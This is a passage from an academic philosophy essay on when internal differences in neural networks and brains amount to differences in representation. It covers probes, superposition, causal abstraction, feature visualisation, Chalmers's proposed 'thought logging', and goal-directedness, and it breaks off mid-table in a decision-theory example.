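The clearest example is an artificial network that Mante and colleagues trained on the monkeys' task. Every unit received information about motion, colour and the cue. When the cue was for motion, a brief pulse of motion caused a lasting shift in the network's state towards one of the choices, while the effect of a brief pulse of colour died away. When the cue was for colour, the reverse happened. The monkeys' brains may not work quite like this. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) describes two mechanisms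 that fit the recordings equally well. In one, as in the artificial network, the cue changes how the population's activity develops. In the other, it subtly changes the inputs. Under either mechanism, motion and colour must affect the population differently, or the monkeys couldn't report one and largely ignore the other.

Having distinct effects isn't enough by itself, which is why Burnston's condition about the task is important. In the table above, *X* + *Y* also has a distinct effect, because it determines the first neuron's activity and has no influence on the second. By that standard alone, we could say that the first neuron represents *X* + *Y* and the second represents *X* − *Y*. If *X* is motion and *Y* is colour, the task gives us a reason not to, because the monkeys' rewards depended on motion on some trials and on colour on others, but never on their sum.

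*The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* suggests a similar standard, which distinguishes vehicles by the properties that a system's own mechanisms respond to. If a network's later layers respond to the sum of two units but not to either unit separately, the sum is the vehicle.

The dispute between Shea and Burnston matters for anyone who wants to break a brain or network down into stages, but much less for whether distinct representations require an internal difference. Both accept that activity varies along one dimension for motion and another for colour, so on either view the two contents correspond to an internal difference.

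### Three features in two dimensions

The monkeys' task involved far fewer variables than cells, so there was plenty of room for perpendicular directions. But a network may need to represent more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. For example, the two neurons in the table above share two features, and the features still have perpendicular directions.

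According to *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a layer that gives each feature its own direction can't represent more features than it has dimensions without some interference between them. But a high-dimensional space has room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks used such arrangements when each feature was rare.

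Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents fur, wheels and feathers by three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If a photograph contains several of these features, the layer's state is the sum of their directions. The next layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the state and that feature's direction, then applying ReLU.

| In the photograph | State of the two neurons | Fur reading | Wheels reading | Feathers reading |
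|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur and wheels | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only fur is present, the dot products for wheels and feathers are both −0.5. ReLU sets these to zero, which removes the interference. When fur and wheels are both present, their readings fall to half their proper size. This seldom matters if the features are rare. If each one appears in 1% of photographs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 3 photographs in 10,000.

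No neuron responds only to fur. The first neuron's activation rises for fur and falls for wheels and feathers, while the second responds to wheels and feathers but not to fur. A photograph of fur and a photograph of wheels still put the layer in different states, as they must under the requirement if their contents differ. When fur and wheels appear together, the layer has a single state, but fur and wheels still correspond to different directions in it. The requirement allows this because different contents don't need different neurons to meet it.

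The first and last rows, by contrast, have identical states, so the requirement implies that their content is the same. That seems right here, since the natural interpretation is that (0, 0) represents the absence of all three features and misrepresents the crowded photograph. As with the twin huskies, anyone claiming that the content differs would have to appeal to what caused the state.

### One signal with two uses

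Sometimes two contents may not even have separate directions. The roundworm *C. elegans* has a reflex that steadies it when something presses on its front end. This reflex would get in the way whenever the worm pushed itself forward, so the signal that makes it move forward also switches the reflex off. Shea suggests that the signal has two contents: an instruction to the muscles to move the worm forward, and information for the steadying mechanism that the worm is about to move.

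The worm might use two copies of the signal, which would be two vehicles. Or the signal might have only one content, an instruction to move, with the suppressed reflex as a further effect. But if Shea's interpretation is correct and there is only one signal, the two contents have the same vehicle at the same time, with no difference in cells, pattern or direction.

This would refute the claim that every content needs its own vehicle, but it wouldn't show that the worm's contents could change while everything inside it stayed the same. The signal has two contents because two mechanisms inside the worm use it differently. An exact duplicate would have the same two mechanisms, so this case gives us no reason to think that the duplicate's signal would differ in content.

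## When does an internal difference amount to a difference in representation?

A network's activations almost always differ between two inputs, even if both are photographs of the same beagle. To show that a classifier represents huskies and wolves differently, a researcher has to find a difference that carries information about which animal is pictured and affects what the network does.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

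The usual first step is to train a probe on activations labelled "husky" or "wolf" and test it on activations from new photographs. High accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the labels, but the probe may have learned much of the distinction itself. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe trained to identify parts of speech from a language model's activations could simply learn that the word "walk" goes with the label "verb", without using any grammatical information the model has computed.

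Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it occurs, and trains another probe of the same design on these labels. *Selectivity* is the first probe's accuracy on the real labels minus the second's accuracy on the random ones. If these are 97% and 95%, selectivity is only 2 points, which means that a probe of this design can learn random labels almost as well as real ones. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the representations encode grammar. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers and about as accurate.

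Low selectivity can be misleading too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that got 74.48% of the random parts of speech right, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it seem the least selective of the methods compared, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't carry information about random labels. This doubt seems right, because each word keeps the same random label throughout, so any activations that identify the word also carry information about its label.

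Researchers can also design a control to test a specific alternative explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe might have done well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes beat the controls by 0.28 on average in one model and 0.26 in another, so they had detected more than position.

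Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property. This is reasonable if "encode" means "carry information about", but a control task doesn't test whether the network uses the information.

### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding gives three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding takes these criteria from widely accepted ideas in philosophy and explains how to test each one on a network.

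Probes test the information criterion. The information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is

I(*Z*;*h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z*|*h*),

where H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* beforehand and H(*Z*|*h*) is the uncertainty that remains once you know *h*. If huskies and wolves are equally common, H(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe's loss is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the right answer, and in the long run this can't be lower than H(*Z*|*h*). A probe that always gives the right animal a probability of 87% has a loss of about 0.2 bits, so the activations must carry at least 0.8 bits. They may carry more, because a better probe might have a lower loss.

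Harding stresses that a single state carries information only as part of a pattern of states across many inputs, and only relative to some way of decoding that pattern. For example, we can learn nothing about dogs from an activation of 6 in unit 41 unless we know how the unit responds to other photographs.

To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher has to remove that information and leave the rest of the state unchanged. This is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers use the information. Harding therefore uses probes as substitutes for those layers. The intervention should make every plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly the same. If the network was using the information, its output should then get worse in an expected way.

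For example, suppose a language model is choosing the verb after "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If a researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model instead gave "was" a probability of 99%, its answer might be worse, but that wouldn't be evidence that it had been using the information about number.

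The researcher tests for misrepresentation by trying to correct a mistake the model has made. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes BERT's state until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, that supports the explanation that it had misrepresented the word. A model whose states carried no information about parts of speech might make the same mistake without misrepresenting the word.

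These tests are hard to carry out when two properties usually occur together. If most of the huskies in the photographs stand on snow, an intervention that removes information about huskies may also remove information about snow. Harding suggests testing on inputs where only one of the properties is present, such as photographs of huskies on grass. If no intervention can change one without the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the state represents.

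*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes and failures. It also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general. Dropping the possibility of error seems risky because it brings back the disjunction problem.

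Harding writes that content supervenes on its vehicle, meaning that content can't differ unless the vehicle does. But the criteria also refer to the task and to what counts as a good output, and neither is part of the activations. Two duplicates of the six-number network could therefore meet the criteria for different properties if one had the task of adding and the other had the task of multiplying.

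### A difference that nothing uses

A network's internal state can carry information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a classifier detects only whether a photograph contains an animal. One of its layers has two units, whose activations are 3 and 1 for a husky and 1 and 3 for a wolf. The next layer responds only to their sum, which is 4 in both cases.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference |
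|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

A probe that subtracts one unit from the other identifies every husky and every wolf. But if a researcher replaces the husky's state with the wolf's, nothing changes in any later layer. The difference meets the information criterion and fails the use criterion. The network has two states, but we have no reason to say that one represents a husky and the other a wolf.

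Unused differences are probably very common. Nikolaou and colleagues found that different prompts nearly always put a language model into different states. A powerful enough probe could therefore, in principle, detect almost any property of the text, but most of these properties don't affect what the model writes.

### Different states with the same content

A difference that one part of a network uses may also have no effect on another part. Low, Giocomo and Williams (2023), in *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference*, trained networks of 248 units to output their position on a circular track at each step, given their velocity. The networks also received occasional brief signals that the context had switched between two possibilities, and had to remember the current one. The 15 trained networks always got the context right, and after 300 steps their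 position estimates were off by about 8 degrees on average.

The experiment modeled what neuroscientists call remapping in mice. Cells in the entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation, tend to be active when the animal is in particular places. While mice ran along a virtual track, these cells sometimes remapped, switching to a different map of the track although it hadn't changed.

The artificial networks remapped too. When the context switched, many units became active at different places on the track, but the network's position output was still correct. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the network's states at the same position in the two contexts, and *W* is the set of weights that produces the position output, this requires *Wx*₁ = *Wx*₂. The difference *x*₂ − *x*₁ must therefore lie in directions that *W* maps to zero. Low and colleagues measured *W*(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and found an average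 of about 0.000009.

Both states plausibly represent the same position, say a quarter of the way round, even though they differ in many units. The network's total content still differs between them, because the network also has to output the context, and it does so using the difference that *W* ignores. The two-unit classifier would resemble this network if we added an output that responded to the difference between its units.

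A researcher could easily misread such a network. A position probe trained in only one context might respond to some of the directions that *W* ignores, and it would then fail when the context changed. That failure would show only that the probe and the network read the states differently, not that the network represents position differently in the two contexts.

Networks with different designs are harder to compare, because unit 41 in one doesn't correspond to unit 41 in the other. One solution is to compare the distances between states. Suppose a network with two hidden units is at (0, 0) for dogs, (3, 0) for wolves and (0, 4) for cars, and a network with three hidden units is at (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 4) and (1, 5, 1) for the same inputs. In both networks, dogs are 3 away from wolves and 4 away from cars, and wolves are 5 away from cars.

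Researchers tried this method on networks with different numbers of hidden units and differently coded inputs, and found that training on the same categorisation task led to similar distances. They used this result to defend Paul Churchland's "state space semantics", which bases content on positions in activation space, against Fodor and Ernest Lepore. If networks can share content only when their units and weights match, two people could hardly ever have the same thought, because their brains always differ in detail. Comparing distances allows the two people's thoughts to have the same content, or at least similar content.

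Neuroscientists compare brains in much the same way. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes a 2008 study of how humans and macaques respond to pictures. In both species, the responses fell into groups for living and non-living things, which contained smaller groups, such as faces and body parts. But Poldrack cautions that there is no single correct way to measure the similarity of two patterns of activity. Researchers usually apply the same measure to both brains, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show that the measure captures what the brains respond to.

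Matching distances also can't establish what the shared content is. The six-number network has the same distances among its states whether it adds or multiplies. Matching distances are better evidence that different states play similar roles than that they represent the same things.

### Do two pairs show the same relation?

A probe usually tests for one property at a time, while causal abstraction can test a hypothesis about a whole series of steps. On this approach, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

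Geiger and colleagues explain this with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The task is to judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces. It is also yes for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, because each pair contains two different things. The answer is no for two diamonds and a smile with a frown. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons haven't managed it so far.

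The obvious algorithm records whether the shapes match in one intermediate variable and whether the faces match in another, then compares the two. A network that gives the right answers needn't work this way, since it might combine all four items in a single step. To find out whether it does, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies part of its internal state from one run into the other.

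Suppose one run has two diamonds and two smiles, and a second run has a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown. The answer is yes in both runs. If the researcher copies only the result for the shapes from the second run into the first, the network should have "different" for the shapes and "same" for the faces, and its answer should change to no.

Geiger and colleagues report that researchers at first couldn't find any groups of units that passed such tests. They found the intermediate variables only after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same states along new axes, each of which can combine the activations of many units.

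To see why rotation can be necessary, let *s* be 1 if the shapes match and −1 if they don't, and let *f* be the same for the faces. Suppose the layer has two units, *u*₁ = 0.8*s* − 0.6*f* and *u*₂ = 0.6*s* + 0.8*f*. The later layers recover *s* as 0.8*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ and *f* as −0.6*u*₁ + 0.8*u*₂, and answer yes if *s* and *f* have the same sign.

| State | *u*₁, *u*₂ | *s* | *f* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
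| First run | 0.2, 1.4 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Second run | −0.2, −1.4 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| First run with *u*₁ from the second | −0.2, 1.4 | 0.68 | 1.24 | yes |
| First run with *u*₂ from the second | 0.2, −1.4 | −0.68 | −1.24 | yes |
| First run with *s* from the second | −1.4, 0.2 | −1 | 1 | no |

Copying either unit alone leaves the answer at yes, so a researcher who tried only single units would conclude that the network has no separate variable for the shapes. Copying *s*, which changes both units at once, changes the answer to no, as predicted.

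This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because it shows that the difference between "the shapes match" and "the shapes don't match" has its own effect on the later layers, even though *s* and *f* share all their units.

### If any mapping will do

Rotation is a mild form of redescription. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if a researcher may use any reversible mapping, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm that gives the right answers counts as an abstraction of every network that gives them. The main assumptions are that different inputs always put a layer into different states, and that for each possible output, some state of the layer produces it.

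Suppose someone claims that a layer computes an irrelevant variable *V*, such as whether the first shape is blue. Each state comes from only one input, so a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from the state and assign the value of *V*. If the researcher then copies *V* from one run into another, the result may be a combination that never occurs naturally. The mapping can translate this combination into whichever unused state makes the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts, so, roughly speaking, the test succeeds only because the mapping contains the algorithm.

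Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such mappings could be learned in practice. For the task with two pairs, they trained a network with three layers of 16 units, which got more than 99% of the answers right. They scored each mapping by how often copying part of a state gave the output that the algorithm predicted. With linear mappings, the scores for the intermediate variables fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables were no longer there. With non-linear mappings, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex mapping even scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

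The language models' task was to complete short texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's intermediate variable records the order of the names. In the Pythia family, the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned this task. Yet non-linear mappings scored 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size. A randomly initialised model can't complete the texts, so the mapping must have supplied the solution.

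One response is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest model tested, which has 410 million parameters, the score for linear mappings rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as it should in a good test. But Sutter and colleagues point out that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the mappings may have learned part of the task themselves. A linear mapping would also miss anything a network represents non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, although they know of no clear case in a large pretrained language model.

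A better safeguard is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear mapping on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with another, the mapping scored low. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible mapping, but they deny that every such implementation explains much. A child who compares the relations between two pairs should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. We can't predict this from a mapping that works only for the faces, so such a mapping gives us little reason to say that the child represents sameness in general.

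### Where the labels come from

Even a simple mapping that works on new inputs doesn't fully determine what an internal state represents. As with the six-number network, the labels for the inputs and the output come from outside the network. Geiger and colleagues can say that an intermediate state represents "the two faces have the same expression" only because they assume that the inputs stand for faces.

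Suppose someone connects a copy of the network to a different camera system, so that the signals that used to indicate a smile and a frown now indicate an up arrow and a down arrow. If the network receives the same signals, every copying experiment has the same result as before. But the state that the first researcher labelled "same expression" now gets the label "same direction".

Pierucci and colleagues separate locating an internal distinction from interpreting it. A researcher may be able to find a distinction repeatedly, change it and predict the results without having any human concept for what it represents. Most probes can't reveal such a case, because researchers have to choose the labels before training the probe.

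### Which pattern is the vehicle?

In the cases so far, the researcher has known which states to compare. Mace argues in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that this is often unclear in neuroscience. Researchers can genetically modify mice so that active neurons glow green, then identify a group of neurons involved in a memory. But the vehicle of the memory might be the arrangement of the active cells, the connections between them, or their links to other brain areas. For a single cell, it might be the timing of each electrical pulse or the average number of pulses per second.

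The problem becomes serious when researchers say they have found the same vehicle again, on another day or in another animal. No two patterns match exactly, so researchers have to decide which differences to ignore, which Mace calls coarse-graining. We do the same when we count "cat" and "CAT" as the same word despite their different shapes. Researchers average over many cells or smooth out the timing of pulses, and these methods work well enough for experiments. But the methods might group together patterns that the brain treats differently, or discard details that it relies on. Mace concludes that finding a coarse-grained pattern again doesn't prove it is a real vehicle.

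Some of this difficulty disappears for artificial networks, because researchers can record every activation and change any of them precisely. They still have to decide what to compare. Low and colleagues' networks have two vehicles for the same position if we list all 248 activations, but only one if we count just the part that *W* responds to. The second way of counting seems better for explaining the reported position, since it follows a distinction built into the network, but it would be useless for explaining how the network reports the context.

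Sparse autoencoders provide another example. Researchers train these networks to describe each of a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Depending on its settings, an autoencoder might find a single direction for dogs, or separate ones for beagles and poodles. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose between such results, and suggest that there may be no single correct division of a network. A coarse division might be better for predicting when the model writes "dog", and a fine one for predicting when it writes "poodle".

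If so, whether a beagle and a poodle have the same vehicle depends on how finely we divide the states. Some divisions are still better than others. Mace draws on four conditions that Shea proposed in 2007 for grouping a network's states into vehicles. The grouping should capture something about how the network does its task, ignore the details of particular weights and activations, be one that different networks trained on the task could share, and help explain why the network succeeds on new examples. A grouping based on whether the fifth decimal digit of unit 41's activation is odd would almost certainly fail these conditions.

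### What a failed search shows

A researcher who probes a network's activations for a difference between huskies and wolves and finds none may have missed one that is there. According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), people often take a probe's poor performance to mean that the property isn't present in the activations. *DirectProbe* (2021) points out that results depend on the type of classifier, how it is trained and its random starting weights.

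A probe may be too simple for the way the network stores the information. Linear probes for black and white discs failed on Othello-GPT, for example, while probes with a hidden layer succeeded. More complex methods can fail too. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that copies the first item and works out the answer from it in one step. Their non-linear mappings scored about 50%, the same as guessing. They attribute this to the mappings' limited capacity, because further experiments suggested that the layers did contain the first item.

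The researcher may also have looked in the wrong place. After "The dog slept because it" or "The wolf slept because it", a probe on the model's initial activations at "it" will find no difference between the two sentences, however powerful the probe is, because the difference is stored with the earlier words.

Small samples can also hide a difference. Suppose a probe would be right 55% of the time in the long run, compared with 50% for guessing. Its measured accuracy on *n* test photographs typically varies by about √(0.25/*n*). This is 5 percentage points for 100 photographs, so a score of 55% could easily be luck. For 10,000 it is half a point, and the same score would be convincing. If the network treats huskies differently only in the 1% of photographs that show them pulling a sledge, a random sample of 100 will contain no such photograph 37% of the time.

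Interventions can fail for similar reasons. If a network records the animal in two places and either one is enough for the right output, removing the information from one place does not change the output. Harding also warns that an intervention may remove the information that a probe reads but not the information that later layers read. She recommends training several different probes and checking the intervention against all of them.

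Failing to find an internal difference is more informative when the same method finds a comparable one. If a probe can't distinguish huskies from wolves but can distinguish beagles from poodles, at the same layer and with the same number of photographs, the failure is less likely to be due to a weak probe or a small sample. The network might still store the two distinctions in different ways, or at different layers.

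A probe that finds no difference doesn't show that the states are identical. Showing that would require directly comparing every activation at a cut. So a failed probe isn't a counterexample to the internal-difference requirement, even if a researcher has good outside reasons to think that the states for the husky and the wolf have different contents.

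## Must differences in belief, goal or reasoning be found inside the network?

A researcher who finds a unit that stands for dogs still doesn't know whether the network believes there is a dog in the garden, wants one there, or is only supposing there is one to see what follows. Philosophers call believing, wanting and supposing propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as "there is a dog in the garden". The attitude can matter more than the proposition. As Chalmers points out, an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

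Beliefs also persist when nothing activates them, which is why Ramsey and colleagues wouldn't identify them with patterns of activation. Chalmers says that a network would encode these lasting beliefs in its weights, and its current judgments in its activations. Two language models could therefore have the same activations while processing a soup recipe but different beliefs about the capital of France. This is consistent with the internal-difference requirement, because the weights are part of the network, but a researcher who compared only the activations would miss the difference.

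### Following a rule that nothing in the brain applies

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that detecting an internal representation with interpretability methods is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a genuine mental state or operation. Suppose someone tells the chatbot Claude that A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, and Claude concludes that A implies D. A logician could derive this by assuming A and using modus ponens three times to reach B, then C, then D. These steps don't appear in Claude's answer, and anyone who looks inside sees only linear algebra. Cappelen and Dever still think we should say by default that Claude reasoned, because correct answers to complex questions are usually a sign of reasoning. They accept that this evidence isn't conclusive, since a system could have memorised the answers.

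To argue that detection isn't necessary, they use human grammar. Linguists explain how we form sentences by citing complex rules that ordinary speakers can't describe. Consider three speakers who talk in the same way:

- Ada's brain has a "Chomsky module", which applies the rules every time she speaks.
- Bea's brain has the module too, but she normally speaks by taking a sentence she remembers and swapping some of the words. When her brain is less busy, the module checks sentences made by such shortcuts, and her brain changes any shortcut that fails.
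- Cleo has only the shortcuts, and a linguist corrects her when she breaks a rule.

Cappelen and Dever hold that all three follow the rules. They add that the speech community could do the linguist's job. A scan of Bea's brain while she talks would show only the shortcuts, yet we would judge her sentences by the module's rules.

Bea's case doesn't rule out an internal difference. The module is in her brain, and a researcher could find it by looking in another place or at another time. In Cleo's case, the checking happened outside her, but it left traces. If the linguist had insisted on putting every verb last, Cleo would have different shortcuts now.

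A real counterexample needs two different rules that produce the same corrections. Suppose two networks learn to add, each with a teacher who marks its answers. The first teacher uses ordinary addition, and the second uses a rule that matches addition except that the answer is 5 whenever both numbers are above 10,000. No training problem has numbers that large, so the teachers give the same marks, and if all the random choices are also the same, the networks end up with identical weights. Both then answer 50,000 to 20,000 + 30,000. If the rule a network follows is its teacher's, the first network is right and the second has made a mistake, because its rule gives 5.

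Kripke raised a similar puzzle about people, and Cappelen and Dever describe their view as an interpretation of his response. But it seems more natural to say that both networks add and the second teacher failed to teach the unusual rule. The case is a counterexample only for someone who already thinks training history can determine which rule a network follows.

It also matters whether "reasoning" means a process or a standard for judging the result. Another of Cappelen and Dever's examples is the puzzle of how many ways a four-person race can end if exactly two people tie. There are 6 ways to choose the pair and 6 ways to order the three resulting places, so the answer is 36. One network might have memorised "36", while another multiplies 6 by 6. A five-person race would probably reveal this internal difference, because the second network could calculate 10 × 24 = 240. If reasoning means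 working out an answer through intermediate steps, two networks that go through exactly the same states can't differ in whether they reasoned. A standard can more easily come from outside the network, as Cleo's does. Cappelen and Dever would probably resist this distinction, since they regard using the shortcuts as Bea's way of applying the rules.

### A picture of a dog's snout

Cappelen and Dever's argument that detection isn't sufficient concerns feature visualisation, in which researchers look for the image that most strongly activates a particular unit. The researchers might say that the image shows a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by detecting snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the image is only an arrangement of pixels, which the researchers have labelled a snout. Snout detection is the network's own procedure only if something about the network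 makes this an image of a snout. They draw an analogy with the brain: if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show that you were representing Argentina.

This is a good objection to relying on visualisation alone, but researchers can also test whether real snouts activate the unit, and whether switching it off makes the network worse at recognising animals by their snouts. Cappelen and Dever allow that a reliable causal connection with snouts could help to give the image its content, if philosophers can work out the details. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it but doesn't represent the ink, because its owner doesn't use it for anything to do with ink. Similarly, to justify the label "snout", researchers need evidence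 that the unit helps the network do something that depends on snouts.

The unit in the snout example has high activation for some photographs and low activation for others, whatever anyone calls it, so the example doesn't show a mental difference without an internal one. But finding this internal difference doesn't settle what the unit represents. Even if we labelled the unit correctly, we would know only which feature it represents, not whether the network believes or wants anything.

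### Logging a system's attitudes

Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal for research on attitudes. A second system would take facts about an AI system's computation and keep a running list of the AI system's attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgment with a credence (degree of confidence) of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that Paris is the capital of France or pigs can fly, and so on without end. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the active or most significant attitudes.

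Current methods do parts of this job. Researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises visitors to fly there. But given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit may have changed how it continues certain phrases rather than what it believes. Probes can test only for propositions that someone has chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for, but these are mostly concepts rather than whole propositions. A model's written reasoning does contain whole propositions, but it is often wrong about how the model reached its answer.

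Chalmers admits that externalism makes logging harder. If what a system believes depends partly on its surroundings, nobody can work out its beliefs from its computation alone. He suggests supplying the log with facts about the surroundings, restricting it to narrow content, or using such facts where they are available and narrower descriptions where they aren't.

Suppose two copies of an agent each manage a reservoir, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth. The copies are in exactly the same state, and each has just read a gauge marked "Tank 7". The table gives one entry from each copy's log, and in each case the agent judges the proposition true with a credence of 0.9.

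| Chalmers's response | Copy on Earth | Copy on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Add facts about the surroundings | Earth's tank 7 is full of water | Twin Earth's tank 7 is full of XYZ |
| Use only narrow content | The tank this gauge measures is full of the clear liquid around here | The tank this gauge measures is full of the clear liquid around here |
| Mix the two | Earth's tank 7 is full of the clear liquid around here | Twin Earth's tank 7 is full of the clear liquid around here |

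The log would contain these mixed entries if the people building it knew where each copy was installed but hadn't analysed the liquid.

The entries in the top row are the most useful to an engineer who has to check the tank. However, Chalmers notes that the necessary facts may be unknown, and that it isn't obvious in advance how to specify them. It may also be unclear which facts count. If an electrician swaps the cables for tanks 7 and 8, the agent might now have either a false belief about tank 7 or a true one about tank 8. The answer could depend on whether we use a theory based on training history or one based on present causes.

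A researcher could write the narrow entries without knowing where either copy is, and could use them to predict what both copies will do next. But to learn whether either judgment is true, the researcher would also have to find out which tank the gauge measures and look inside it.

Mixed entries seem most practical, though they could make the log harder to follow. If one entry mentions "water" and a later one mentions "the clear liquid around here", a reader might think the agent had changed its mind when only the available information about its surroundings had changed.

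All six entries involve the same attitude, a judgment with a credence of 0.9, and differ only in the proposition. So Twin Earth gives us no reason to think that one duplicate could *believe* its tank is full while the other *wants* it to be full. Those attitudes would normally lead to different behaviour, since an agent that wants a full tank will open the inlet valve if it believes the tank is empty.

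### Goals and the environment

Goals can still depend on the surroundings in the same way that beliefs do. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that an agent's environment partly defines its goal. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search a maze for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, a therapist might tell a client that she is really searching for recognition.

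Suppose the mouse has a duplicate that learned to search in a maze where the yellow thing was always a piece of banana. If we put each mouse in its own copy of a new maze that contains only cheese, both will run to the cheese by the same route. On Rajcic and Søgaard's view, it is at least arguable that the first mouse has found what it was looking for and the second hasn't. The difference in their goals would then affect whether they succeeded but not where they went. An internalist could say that both were looking for something yellow and both found it.

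Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how specific a goal is. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger? Some of these differences would show up in behaviour. If we replace the cheese with bread and the mouse loses interest, it probably wasn't just looking for food. If everything else is the same, a mouse that would eat the bread must differ internally from one that wouldn't. But no experiment of this kind could tell the two yellow-seeking mice apart.

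Rajcic and Søgaard tried to find goals inside neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

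The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If two networks would sort the same examples differently, they must have different weights, and a researcher could tell them apart by running them on those examples. The probes found no pattern in the raw weights, but Rajcic and Søgaard accept that their design could be the reason. It is also doubtful that a small classifier has a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard's evidence from biology is more interesting. They cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found that brain activity in mice tracked their progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this to mean that the mice didn't need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. If some AI agents work like this, a researcher who looks for a state that represents the goal may not find one, even though internal states guide the agent to it.

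### When the evidence fits more than one set of attitudes

Ashby's 2026 conference poster, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, raises a different problem for thought logging. According to interpretivism, a system's attitudes are those assigned by the interpretation that makes the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. Ashby draws on Quine and Davidson to argue that several incompatible interpretations may do this equally well. If so, there is no unique list of attitudes for a log to recover, and the log's entries depend on the interpreter's choices.

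Suppose an agent has to decide whether to back up some files before an update, and it backs them up. Here are two interpretations of its attitudes:

| | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the update will crash | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cost of a backup if it crashes | 1 | 0.4 |
| Cost of a backup if it doesn't crash | 1 | 1.6 |
| Cost of no backup if it crashes | 10 | 4 |
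| Cost of no backup if it doesn't crash | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost of a backup | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of no backup | 2 | 2 |

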